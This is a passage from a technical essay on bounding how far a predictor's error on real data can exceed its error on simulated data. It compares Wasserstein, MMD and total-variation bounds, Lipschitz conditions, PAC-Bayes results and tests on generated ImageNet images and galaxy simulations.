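The bound does not contain L, so it also covers absolute error without a cap, for which the total variation penalty was infinite. In the one-dimensional version of Dudley and Eisenberg's linear system, the real next state differs from the simulated one by δx. Moving each simulated next state by δx turns Q into P, and the average distance moved is 0.80δ. Only the targets move, and absolute error changes by no more than the target does, so K = 1 is enough. At δ = 1, the mean absolute error of f*_Q rises from 0.80 in simulation to 1.13 in reality, and the bound is 1.60.

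Every transport plan gives an upper bound on W1, so the plan in this calculation need not be optimal. Someone who knows how to correct simulated examples into real ones can therefore calculate a valid penalty from the average size of the correction.

Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz. A common substitute is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s(x)), where the label y is −1 or 1 and the sign of the score s(x) is the prediction. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so its average is at least the error rate. Lee and Raginsky show that the hinge loss has a Lipschitz constant K equal to the larger of the score's steepest slope and twice the score's largest absolute value.

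On the segments, take the score 10·(t − ½), cut off at −1 and 1. Its average hinge loss in simulation is 0.1, all from inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. If ε = 0.01, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the real error rate is at most 0.2. The actual error rate is 0, but nobody who knew only W1 could improve the bound. Moving every simulated input within 0.1 of the boundary just across it, without changing its label, gives another possible real distribution that is also 0.01 from the simulated one. This moves 20 percent of the inputs by 0.05 on average, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so its error rate is 0.2.

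A steeper score has a lower hinge loss in simulation but a higher penalty. With a slope of 100, the hinge loss falls to 0.01 and the penalty rises to 1.

W1 also grows with the number of measurements. For the sensor whose simulated readings are each off by 0.1, it is 0.1·√n for n readings, or 3.2 for 1,000. If the loss depends on the average reading at a rate of 1, its slope with respect to all the readings together is 1/√n, so the penalty is 0.1 for any n. But if the loss depends only on the first reading, with a slope of 1, the penalty for 1,000 readings is 3.2, even though the risk can change by at most 0.1.

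### Comparing the inputs alone

Without real labels, a user can estimate only the distance between the inputs, W1(P_X,Q_X). One way to use it is to modify the proof of the HΔH bound. For absolute error and two K-Lipschitz predictors f and g*, the disagreement |f(x) − g*(x)| is 2K-Lipschitz, so its average changes by at most 2K·W1(P_X,Q_X) between simulated and real inputs. The other steps stay the same and give

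R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + 2K·W1(P_X,Q_X) + λ.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) proved an early error bound using the Wasserstein distance, assuming that the predictors lie in a kernel space. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumed instead that they are Lipschitz. The term λ still depends on labels for the real data.

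Another approach is to assume covariate shift. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) state in *TRACE* that the risk then changes by at most K·W1(P_X,Q_X) if, for each fixed label, the loss is K-Lipschitz in the input. This condition is not sufficient. Suppose the label is 0 for inputs below ½ and 1 for inputs above it, simulated inputs lie just below ½, real inputs lie just above it, and a classifier always outputs 0. For a fixed label, its loss does not depend on the input, so K and the bound are zero, but its error rate rises from 0 on simulated data to 1 on real data. The proof does not account for label probabilities changing with the input. A correct version must limit how fast they change.

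### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) limits the norm of the loss instead of its slope. The norm comes from a kernel k(z, z′), which measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2s²), is 1 for identical points and close to zero for points much farther apart than the width s. With z′ fixed, the kernel is a function of z, and weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, form a space of functions. A function in this space has a large norm if it is large or changes quickly. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton et al., 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between the averages of a function g under P and Q, over all g in the space with a norm of at most 1.

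The bound follows from a property of kernel spaces, which is that the value g(z) equals the inner product of g with the bump k(z, ·). Averaging over real z gives E_P[g] = ⟨g, μ_P⟩, where μ_P is the average bump under P, and likewise for Q. If the loss of f, as a function g of x and y, has a norm of at most M, then

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| = |⟨g, μ_P − μ_Q⟩| ≤ M·‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ = M·MMD(P,Q).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. It becomes an equality when g is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q, and for this reason MMD equals the norm of that difference. Expanding the square gives

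MMD² = E[k(z₁, z₂)] − 2·E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₁′, z₂′)],

where z₁ and z₂ are independent real examples and z₁′ and z₂′ are independent simulated ones. These are plain averages, whereas W1 requires a search over plans, and this simplicity has helped researchers to compute MMD bounds on image tasks.

With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, two points on the same segment have an average similarity of 0.92. For points on different segments, the average is 0.92 × exp(−ε²/2), where ε is the gap between the segments. At ε = 0.01, this gives an MMD of 0.0096, nearly the same as W1. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, moving a point by a distance d moves its Gaussian bump by at most d/s, so MMD is at most W1/s. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives this comparison for a wider family of kernels, and conditions for a converse.

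The kernel determines which differences between distributions the distance can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. This does not matter for linear predictors under squared error, because their risk depends only on the means, variances and covariances of x and y.

The norm M is the main difficulty for neural networks. Every function in a Gaussian kernel space is infinitely smooth, but networks with the common ReLU units have kinks, so their loss is usually not in the space. The bound then applies only to a smooth approximation of the loss, and the approximation error must be added to it.

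### Right on one segment, wrong on the other

A classifier could output the correct label when the first coordinate is above ε/2 and the opposite label otherwise. It would be right on every simulated input and wrong on every real one. Such a classifier exists for any positive ε, so a small W1 alone does not ensure a low real error.

The bounds still hold for this classifier, but they are vacuous. Its loss rises from 0 to 1 across a gap of ε, so K is at least 1/ε and K·W1 is at least 1. The table shows that the bounds for all three distances are vacuous at ε = 0.01.

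| Distance | What it requires of the loss | Value | Smallest constant for a loss of 0 on one segment and 1 on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Lies between 0 and L | 1 | L = 1 |
| W1 | Slope at most K | 0.01 | K = 100 |
| MMD | Kernel norm at most M | 0.0096 | M = 104 |

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, treat the three distances as one family. Each is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over some set of functions. They also prove that the closer two distributions are in W1 or MMD, the less smooth a classifier that separates them must be. A smoothness condition is useful here because a classifier that does well on simulated data but badly on real data has to tell the two apart, and when the distributions are close, it can do so only by changing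 abruptly between them.

Odunlami and colleagues, whose bounds for simulators that cover the real inputs appeared earlier, prove a general version for two labels and covariate shift. Suppose the simulator gives probability zero to a set that contains all real inputs. Consider the classifier that chooses the more likely label on simulated inputs and the less likely one on real inputs, and suppose some member of the hypothesis class disagrees with it with probability at most τ under either distribution. Then that member satisfies

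R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*_Q) ≤ τ  and  R_P(f) ≥ 1 − R_P(f*_P) − τ.

If a perfect predictor exists, the real error is at least 1 − τ. When the simulator misses only some of the real inputs, the same construction makes the classifier almost as wrong as possible on those inputs. A more expressive class can approximate the bad classifier more closely, so τ can be smaller and the worst-case real error larger.

The theorem doesn't imply that training finds this predictor. What training finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

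Lee and Raginsky's training method excludes such predictors by minimising the worst-case risk, which is a predictor's highest risk on any distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the training distribution. On the segments with ρ = ε = 0.01, these distributions include the real one, so the bad classifier has a worst-case error of 1. The classifier that compares t with ½ has a worst-case error of 0.2, which occurs when inputs are moved across the boundary, so the method would prefer it. For a K-Lipschitz loss, the worst-case risk exceeds the real risk by at most 2Kρ if ρ is at least the true distance. With a smaller ρ, the distributions considered may not include the real one.

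### A Lipschitz condition that restores the guarantee

Odunlami and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting how fast both the network and the true label probabilities can change. They limit the slope of the log-odds of label 1, which is the logarithm of the ratio of label 1's probability to label 0's. A classifier changes its prediction where its log-odds change sign. Let h be the network's log-odds and h* the true log-odds. The slope of h is at most K_h for every network in the class, and the slope of h* is at most K*. Both labels must also have at least a fixed positive probability at every input.

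Take a simulated input x on which the network predicts the more likely label. Its reach is

r(x) = min(|h(x)|/K_h, |h*(x)|/K*).

Neither log-odds can fall to zero within this distance of x, so the network also predicts the more likely label at every real input closer than r(x). The theorem follows directly:

R_P(f) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ probability that a real input is beyond the reach of every such x.

To apply the bound to the segments, suppose the labels are noisy, with true log-odds of 4·(t − ½) on both segments. Suppose also that the network has learned these log-odds exactly and that K_h is 4. The reach of a simulated input is then |t − ½|, its distance to the decision boundary. The real input directly opposite is ε away, so it is within reach unless t is less than ε from ½. With ε = 0.01, the network's excess error is therefore at most 0.02. If ε is above ½, no real input is within reach of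 any simulated one, and the bound is 1.

A gap between the supports is therefore harmless for inputs much farther from the decision boundary than the gap is wide. The bound also depends on the permitted steepness. If the class allows slopes of up to 40, every reach shrinks to a tenth, and the bound from looking only at opposite points rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The bad classifier has to change sign within ε, which requires a slope so steep that its reach ends before the other segment.

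A developer can enforce K_h during training. Odunlami and colleagues did so in a small test of the theorem by shrinking the network's weight matrices after every step. But K* is a property of the real world, so a developer cannot confirm it from simulated data. The condition on K* rules out Ben-David and colleagues' example, in which simulated and real points alternate along a line with opposite labels, because the true log-odds would have to change sign between any two neighbouring points.

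The paper also contains a bound with W1 in it. It limits the excess error to a constant times

√(ε_F + r_N + K·W1(P_X,Q_X)),

where ε_F is the approximation floor and r_N the sampling term from their earlier theorems. Here K is K_h plus the steepest slope of the true label probability times (b + b*), where b and b* are the largest absolute log-odds of the network and the truth. The second part of K is what the argument in *TRACE* left out.

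The W1 bound can be vacuous where the reach theorem is informative. In the small test, simulated points filled a disk of radius 1, and real points filled a thin ring around it, out to a radius of 1.1. W1 is about 0.38. The true label probability has a slope of up to 1, and its log-odds reach 2.94. If the network's log-odds have the same range, K is at least 5.9, and the W1 bound is at least 2.1 even after perfect training. Under the reach theorem, if the network has learned the true log-odds and the class allows no steeper slope, at most about 3 percent of real points can be out of reach. Odunlami and colleagues recommend the reach theorem over the W1 bound. They add that lowering the permitted slope can raise the approximation floor, so the W1 bound may be lowest at some intermediate slope.

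### The direction of the gap

W1 does not distinguish a shift across the decision boundary from a shift along it. Odunlami and colleagues tested both on points in a plane. They started with identical simulated and real distributions and gradually moved the simulated one away, either vertically (across the boundary) or horizontally (along it). Moving a distribution by a distance s in any direction gives a W1 of s, so the bound's distance term was the same for both shifts.

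Vertical and horizontal moves produced very different errors. Vertical moves removed one of the two classes from the training data, and the error on real points jumped from near the lowest possible value to that of random guessing. At a vertical shift of about 0.225, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst did no better than random guessing. With horizontal moves, the median error stayed well below that of guessing even when the two distributions no longer overlapped, though individual runs varied widely.

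For the non-overlapping horizontal case, the researchers also deliberately built a bad classifier by adding real points with inverted labels to the training data. Its error was within 0.17 percentage points of the lowest possible on simulated data and within 0.16 points of the highest possible on real data.

### Generated copies of ImageNet photographs

The same team then repeated the tests on images, using 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and the captions served as prompts for four image generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced a counterpart to every photograph. HunyuanImage 3.0 produced only 1,000 because it takes so much computation. The four generators produced 32,200 images in total.

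In one test, a classifier based on V-JEPA had to tell real images from generated ones. V-JEPA is a large network whose training data did not include ImageNet. The researchers describe the classifier's accuracy as almost perfect, although many of the generated images look photorealistic. They chose this test because two distributions have completely separate supports exactly when some function can tell them apart without error.

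They take the result as evidence that the supports are mostly separate. It is strong evidence that TV is close to 1, since an accuracy of a on equal numbers of real and generated images implies a TV of at least 2a − 1, but it is weaker evidence of separate supports. If 10,000 sensor readings were each off by 0.1 standard deviations, a classifier could tell real from simulated data with about three errors in ten million, yet every possible set of readings would have positive density under both distributions. The distinction makes little practical difference, though, because the density ratio in that case varies so much that bounds based on it are useless too.

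Odunlami and colleagues also trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. It had an error of up to 0.5 percent on generated images and 99.25 percent on real ones, so a developer who tested it only on generated images would consider it excellent. But this behaviour required training on wrongly labelled real images, and they think normal training would almost certainly never produce such a network.

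To find out what normal training does, 90 networks from 14 architecture families were trained on generated images alone. The families ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to convolutional networks and vision transformers, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. For each generator, networks with lower error on held-out generated images also tended to have lower error on real photographs. The relation was roughly linear, with a squared correlation (r²) as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

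If the supports are mostly separate, the data alone cannot explain this correlation. Odunlami and colleagues attribute it to the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning that their architectures and training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Why these biases help so much is an open question.

Estimates of K from data may not distinguish a normal network from a deliberately bad one. Anjidani and colleagues call the exact constant intractable and instead use a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the loss gradients on held-out examples. The bad classifier on the segments is flat around almost every simulated input, so its estimated K would be close to zero, although its true K is at least 1/ε. For normally trained networks, a score that combined the input shift with the change in the model's outputs was still a good warning signal. Among 20 retrained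 image classifiers, its rank correlation with the increase in error on the original data was 0.94.

The correlation over the 90 networks is good evidence that generated images can help choose between architectures, but it does not show that a network's errors on real and generated images are similar in size. r² would be the same if every network's error were 20 percentage points higher on real images than on generated ones. The set-up was also favourable because every generated image was modelled on a real photograph, whereas a simulator of a new disease has no such originals to copy.

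## Which divergences can be estimated, and how tight the bounds are

A bound on real-data error works as a guarantee only if the user can estimate every term from available data, can compute it for the network in use, and gets a result lower than the worst possible error. The HΔH bound does not meet the first condition because λ depends on real labels. It usually does not meet the second either, because nobody can search all pairs of large networks for the largest change in disagreement. For the simulator with small errors in 1,000 sensor readings, the total variation bound is no lower than the worst possible error, even if the user knows the distance exactly.

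The first test is hard to pass because a guarantee requires an upper limit on the divergence, and most measurements of the gap between simulated and real data give only a lower limit.

### What a classifier proves about total variation

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell real examples from simulated ones. Let A be the set of examples that it labels as real. Its accuracy is P(A) on real examples and 1 − Q(A) on simulated ones. If a is the average of the two, called the balanced accuracy, then

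P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1.

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, so TV ≥ 2a − 1, where a is a classifier's accuracy at telling simulated from real examples when both are equally common. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) subtracts a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation to allow for sampling error. With an accuracy of 0.9 on 1,000 simulated and 1,000 real held-out examples, TV is at least 0.78 with 95 percent confidence.

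Once the accuracy a reaches 0.75, TV is at least ½ and the basic bound on excess risk is vacuous. This is the case for the generated photographs, which a classifier separated almost perfectly from real ones. Low accuracy, however, does not guarantee that TV is small. In the sensor example, the best classifier that uses a single reading is right 52 percent of the time, which shows only that TV is at least 0.04, although the true value is 0.89.

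*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a classifier with accuracy a, 2a − 1 is below TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess risk. The paper suggests that synthetic data can count as similar to real data if no classifier gives a large lower bound on TV. But a classifier's excess risk can't be calculated without already knowing TV, because the lowest possible error is (1 − TV)/2.

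An assumption about the distributions can make it possible to bound the shortfall. For Gaussian data, Tao and colleagues prove that the shortfall goes to zero at a known rate if the classifier can use every product of two measurements. With 1,000 measurements per example, such a classifier has about 500,000 coefficients, and their bound becomes small only when there are many more examples than coefficients.

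Classifying points with the usual probability cutoff of 0.5 can also hide a difference between the distributions. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional Gaussian and another 10,000 from a distribution in which 1 percent of points came from a displaced cluster. If the second sample were real data, the cluster would be a rare kind of case missing from the simulator. The TV between the two distributions is 0.0097. With the 0.5 cutoff, a random forest did no better than chance at telling the samples apart. When it assigned points to the second sample only at probabilities above 0.7, its accuracy was 0.9987 on the first sample and 0.0075 on the second, which gives a TV estimate of 0.006 before any allowance for sampling error. Michel and Näf's method searches over cutoffs and corrects for the search.

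Comparing single features of the data, such as reporting delays, also gives only a lower limit on TV. Without real labels, even the exact distance between the input distributions is only a lower limit on the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Likewise, if some event is five times as frequent in reality as in simulation, the maximum density ratio B is at least 5 but may be far higher.

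### Why data alone cannot give an upper limit

Suppose a simulator has continuous outputs and matches the real distribution exactly, so the TV between them is 0. In a second case, all real data come from a fixed list of a billion points previously drawn from the simulator. TV is then 1, because the list has probability 1 under the real distribution and 0 under the simulator. Yet 1,000 real examples from the list would contain a repeat with a probability of only about 0.0005, and without a repeat they look exactly like 1,000 fresh simulations. A method that gives a valid upper limit in the second case must therefore return 1 almost as often in the first.

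*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that any upper confidence limit on TV that is valid for all distributions must be trivial. It proposes a relaxed version of TV, the blurred distance, for which informative upper limits exist. But an upper limit on the blurred distance cannot also be an upper limit on TV, so it can't replace TV in the basic bound. The other divergences based on density ratios are no easier to limit from above, since KL, χ² and B are all infinite in the world with the list.

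A lower limit needs no such assumptions. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a general method, which is to take the lowest value of the quantity being estimated among all distributions compatible with the data. The highest value would be useless for TV, because the compatible distributions include ones like the list of a billion points.

Point estimates do no better in the worst case. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) cites a theorem about estimating the lowest possible error of a classifier that separates two continuous distributions. For any estimation method and any sample size, there are distributions for which the estimate is off by almost ¼ on average. This means being off by almost ½ in TV, which is no better than always answering ½.

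With a finite number S of possible outcomes, the divergence can be estimated, but doing so can take many examples. Jiao, Han and Weissman's best method has an error of about √(S/(n·ln n)) with n examples, so n must be well above S/ln S. A record with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible values, which makes S/ln S about 76,000. With 40 entries, S/ln S is about 40 billion. Unlimited simulated data hardly helps, because the worst-case error is essentially the same when one of the two distributions is known exactly.

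Some estimators converge to the right value without any model of the data, but nobody can say when they are close to it. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, use an f-divergence that, for equal numbers of real and simulated examples, is

D = ½ ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q).

The divergence D can be estimated by pooling the real and simulated examples, connecting them all with the shortest possible tree, and counting the links that join a real example to a simulated one. The estimate is near 0 when the two kinds are well mixed, because about half the links join them, and near 1 when they are far apart, because only one link does. Under covariate shift, with a fixed rule for the labels, the real error rate is at most R_Q(f) + 2√D, where R_Q(f) is the error rate on simulated data. Computing this bound requires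 no real labels. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the total variation distance is at most √D, so a penalty of √D would suffice. With the factor of 2, the bound is vacuous once D reaches ¼.

The larger problem is that D is hard to estimate. In the sensor example, the average squared distance is 2,010 between a real and a simulated example and 2,000 between two of the same kind, with a standard deviation of about 89. The tree would therefore link examples of the same kind only slightly more often than chance, and with a realistic number of examples the estimate would be far below the true D, which is at least 0.79. Berisha and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic and that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. They used the bound to choose speech features for detecting one neurological disorder after training on another. The chosen features gave the highest accuracy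 in 8 of 12 pairings, which is evidence that the bound helps to select features, but not that it is useful as a guarantee.

### Sample sizes for Wasserstein distance and MMD

TV, W1 and MMD are each the largest difference, over some set of functions, between a function's averages under P and Q. Computing the largest difference between two samples instead gives an estimate that is too high on average. The function with the largest true difference has the same difference in the samples on average, but another function may have a larger one by chance. Overestimating is the safe direction for a guarantee, and the size of the overestimate depends on the set of functions.

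Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Samples from two continuous distributions share no points, so the event "this is one of the real examples" has probability 1 in the real sample and 0 in the simulated one. The TV between the samples is therefore always 1, and, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out, it does not converge to the TV between the distributions.

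W1 allows only functions with a limited slope, and its sample value does converge if the data lie in a bounded region. Changing one of n real examples changes it by at most the region's diameter divided by n, so it rarely falls far below its average. With n real examples and unlimited simulations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

W1(P,Q) ≤ sample value + diameter·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

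For 1,000 real examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.04 times the diameter. That term does not depend on dimension, but the sample value does. Even if the simulator is perfect, all of the real distribution's probability mass has to move to the n examples, which are sparse in a high-dimensional space. For data with a density in d > 2 dimensions, the average distance is of order n^(−1/d), a result that *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces to work by Dudley in the 1960s. Ignoring constants, the distance in ten dimensions is 0.50 for 1,000 examples and 0.25 for a million. In 100 dimensions, it is 0.87 for a million.

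Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have measurements. Weed and Bach prove that the convergence rate depends on this intrinsic dimension and can change with scale. If noise spreads data slightly around a low-dimensional surface, the distance can fall quickly at first as the sample grows, then more slowly once it is comparable to the noise. An outbreak series governed mainly by a few parameters may behave like this, so a moderate sample would give a tighter upper limit than the number of weeks in the series suggests.

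The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can be estimated from n samples of each distribution with an error of order 1/√n in any dimension. A kernel maps each sample to a vector, and MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average vectors. When the vectors have length at most 1, averaging n independent ones leaves an error of about 1/√n, however many coordinates they have.

| Distance | Order of the error with n real examples | Increase in n that halves it |
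|---|---|---|
| TV, S possible outcomes | √(S/(n·ln n)) | A little less than 4 times |
| TV, continuous data | Does not shrink in the worst case | None is enough |
| W1, d > 2 dimensions | n^(−1/d) | 2^d times |
| MMD | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The last row makes MMD look better than it is, because MMD can shrink as the dimension grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a formula for the MMD between two Gaussians with variance 2 whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, using a kernel of width 1. MMD is 0.29 in one dimension, 0.12 in five and 0.0004 in twenty, while TV rises from 0.28 to 0.89. In twenty dimensions, an error of 1/√n is larger than the MMD until n reaches several million. For the bound M·MMD to hold there, a loss whose averages under the two distributions differ by 0.5 must have a norm M of at least about 1,200. A wider kernel would slow the decline in MMD, but M also depends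 on the kernel.

### Four bounds computed on image tasks

Researchers often derive bounds to motivate a training method and never calculate their values. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds for predictors that have labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled data from another. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound. Even under covariate shift and with full coverage of real inputs, 22 of the bounds contained a term that requires real labels. Nine were tractable for neural networks, and only two of those nine didn't require real labels. Many of the others involve a search over the hypothesis class, and they note that an incomplete search gives a lower limit.

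They then computed four bounds on two tasks designed to be favourable. One was the X-ray task described earlier, in which the network had to recognise images with no finding. The other used handwritten digits, either plain or blended with patches of photographs, and the network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In the training set, one twelfth of the zeros were blended, two twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten twelfths of the nines. The test set contained the remaining images. Both tasks were built to have covariate shift, full coverage and a maximum density ratio of about 11.

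To account for the limited training data, Breitholtz and Johansson used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly drawn network. The user chooses a prior distribution π over the network's weights before looking at the data that will evaluate the bound. Training then produces a second distribution, ρ, here a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. With importance weights and m evaluation examples, their bound states that for any γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

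average real error ≤ (1/γ)·average weighted error + B·[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

If both distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation σ, KL(ρ‖π) is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Training moves a network's many weights far from their random starting values, so KL is very large when the prior is centred on those values. All four bounds were vacuous with such priors, even on the digits.

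A data-dependent prior starts closer to ρ. The researchers trained a network for one pass over part of the training data, often 30 percent, and centred the prior on the result. They then trained on all the data for up to five more passes and centred ρ on the final weights. They evaluated the bound on the rest of the data, which had not influenced the prior. The two centres were now close together, so KL was much smaller. A larger B requires a smaller KL. With γ = ½ and 100,000 evaluation examples, the last term stays below 0.1 if KL is under about 5,000 without shift, or under about 450 when B is 11.

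| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Needs real labels | Result with data-dependent priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the changes in disagreement and in joint error between random networks | Yes | Lowest overall |
| Importance weighting | Weights each error by w(x) | No | Close to the additive bound |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies the joint error by B | No | Generally higher than the first two |
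| MMD | Adds the MMD between the inputs | No | Dominated by the MMD term early in training |

The joint error is the probability that two randomly drawn networks are both wrong. For two labels, the average error equals the joint error plus half the rate of disagreement, and a user can measure disagreement on real inputs without labels. The multiplicative bound therefore has to estimate only the joint error from the training distribution, but it multiplies every joint error by the highest density ratio of any input. Importance weighting multiplies each error by the density ratio of its own input, and the weighted error equals the real error on average. This explains why importance weighting gave the tightest bound computable without real labels.

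The comparison favored the bounds in two ways. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated the weights from the known composition of each dataset, whereas a user would have to estimate them. The MMD bound also assumes that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in the kernel space, but a network's loss may not belong to that space at all, so the bound was not guaranteed to hold for the networks tested. The bounds helped little in deciding when to stop training, because they were lowest at a different point from the real error. They tended to be lower for the architectures that did well, but the researchers call the evidence that they can help choose between models inconclusive.

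Someone with a simulator can avoid the PAC-Bayes term by generating new examples after training. With a million new examples and B equal to 11, the average weighted error on them is within 0.014 of the real error with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee also applies to the single network the user intends to deploy. Scarce data caused much of the looseness that Breitholtz and Johansson found, so their results overstate that part of the looseness for simulated data.

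The weights are harder to estimate. A common method is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated inputs to estimate the probability c that an input is real, then use c/(1 − c) as the weight. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 99 and 999, so an error of 0.009 in c can change a weight about tenfold. No amount of data gives an upper limit on B either, as the example of the world with the list showed. That limit has to come from the simulator's design, and the design of the simulator with 1,024 worlds gives one only if one of those worlds is exactly the real one.

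Later work has mostly swapped the assumption for a different one. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement-discrepancy bound, for example, replaces λ with an assumption about a trained critic. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) belongs to testable learning, in which an algorithm may refuse to return a predictor when it cannot certify that the predictor will transfer. A refusal would be more useful to an agency than a false guarantee, but the agency would still have no forecast.

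### Fitting the relation between distance and error

Another approach is to measure how error grows with distance in cases where both are known. *Debunking Generalization Error* (Acquaviva, Lovell and Ishida, 2020) does this for galaxies. Astronomers want to infer properties such as a galaxy's stellar mass from its spectrum, but they can't check the answers for real galaxies. In earlier work, a network trained on one large cosmological simulation had an error about 25 to 35 percent higher on another simulation than on the first.

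The team generated 20 simulations of about 6,500 galaxies each, with different assumptions about stars and dust. They trained a model on each one to predict stellar mass, tested every model on all 20, and compared the mean squared error with the distance between the training and test simulations. They tried several standard distances, including the Wasserstein distance and KL divergence between two-dimensional maps of the spectra, and differences in covariance. None correlated significantly with the error.

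Acquaviva and colleagues explain that the relation between spectrum and mass differs between simulations, which is conditional shift. A distance between inputs includes all changes in the spectrum, even those unrelated to mass. They therefore trained a random forest on galaxies from all 20 simulations, picked the 100 wavelengths that mattered most for predicting mass, and measured distance on those alone. In the example they plot, the error rose with this distance, and they report similar trends for the other 19 target simulations. The next step would be to fit a curve of error against distance and use it to estimate the error on real spectra from their distance to the simulated ones, but they had not yet done so.

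Such a curve can be far more informative than a bound, because it describes typical errors at a given distance, while a bound has to cover the worst distribution at that distance. For the same reason, the curve doesn't guarantee a limit on the error in any particular case. Some pairs of simulations have errors above the curve, and the error on real data may also be above it.

The method also assumes that real galaxies differ from the simulations in the same way the simulations differ from one another. If real galaxies were in effect one more random draw from the source of the 20 simulations, then even without a curve, a model trained on one simulation would have only a 1 in 20 chance of a larger error on real galaxies than on all 19 others. But the researchers chose the simulations to span the models compatible with current observations, and a process that all 20 leave out could make the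 error on real galaxies larger than the error on any simulation. A shift in the masses could also make the curve inaccurate, since it would change the spectra without changing how mass relates to them.

### The divergences compared

In the table, "remains" means that a term stays in the bound no matter how many examples the simulator produces. The W1 and MMD rows refer to distances between inputs.

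| Divergence | Assumption needed | What a user can estimate without real labels | As simulated data grows | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | An upper limit on the joint distance, from outside knowledge | A lower limit | L·TV remains | Approaches 1 when many measurements are each slightly wrong |
| Density ratio (B or χ²) | Covariate shift, full coverage and a limit on the ratio | Approximate weights and a lower limit on B | The bound falls until only the amplified approximation error remains | Infinite if the simulator misses some real inputs |
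| KL with prior mass | Some simulated world is close to the real one | The world's prior weight, which is known by design | The total excess log loss remains, but its average falls over a longer real sequence if the world is exact | A wrong mechanism adds to the loss at every step |
| HΔH-divergence, discrepancy distance | λ, or the term that replaces it, is small | Usually a lower limit, because the search is incomplete | The divergence and λ remain | Unlabelled data cannot reveal a large λ |
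| Disagreement discrepancy | One labelling rule for both datasets, and a critic at least as damaging as the true labels | Every term, if the assumption holds | The discrepancy remains | Wrong labels in the simulator go unnoticed |
| W1 | Covariate shift, and limits on how fast the loss and the label probabilities change | An upper limit for bounded data, inflated in high dimensions | K·W1 remains | K depends partly on the real world and may be huge |
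| MMD | Covariate shift, and an expected loss with norm at most M | An upper limit with an error of order 1/√n | M·MMD remains | M is unknown, or infinite for many networks |

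## What some labelled real data changes

Someone with labelled examples from the real distribution can measure a predictor's real error instead of bounding it through a divergence. Suppose the predictor f is fixed, its loss lies between 0 and L, and n independent real examples are available. Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on them differs from R_P(f) by at most

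L·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For classification error, with 1,000 labelled real examples and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is 0.043. A classifier that mislabels 12 percent of the examples therefore has an error rate on real data between 7.7 and 16.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This result doesn't assume covariate shift, coverage or smoothness, and it doesn't require knowledge of the simulator. Le and colleagues' 500 hand-labelled Captchas were enough to show that their network's error rate on real Captchas was above 90 percent.

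Replacing Rosenfeld and Garg's critic with labels also doesn't increase the sampling error. With unlimited simulations, the sampling term in their bound is √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) for m unlabelled real inputs, and a one-sided Hoeffding bound has the same term for m labelled ones. Once those inputs are labelled, neither the critic nor the assumption about it is needed.

The predictor must be fixed before anyone looks at the examples. If a developer uses the same 1,000 examples to compare eight networks, 2/δ becomes 16/δ, and all eight measured errors are within 5.4 percentage points of the true ones. A developer cannot validate a network in this way with examples that helped to train it.

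### When direct validation is unavailable

Direct validation is impossible for targets that nobody observes, such as the true number of infections in an outbreak.

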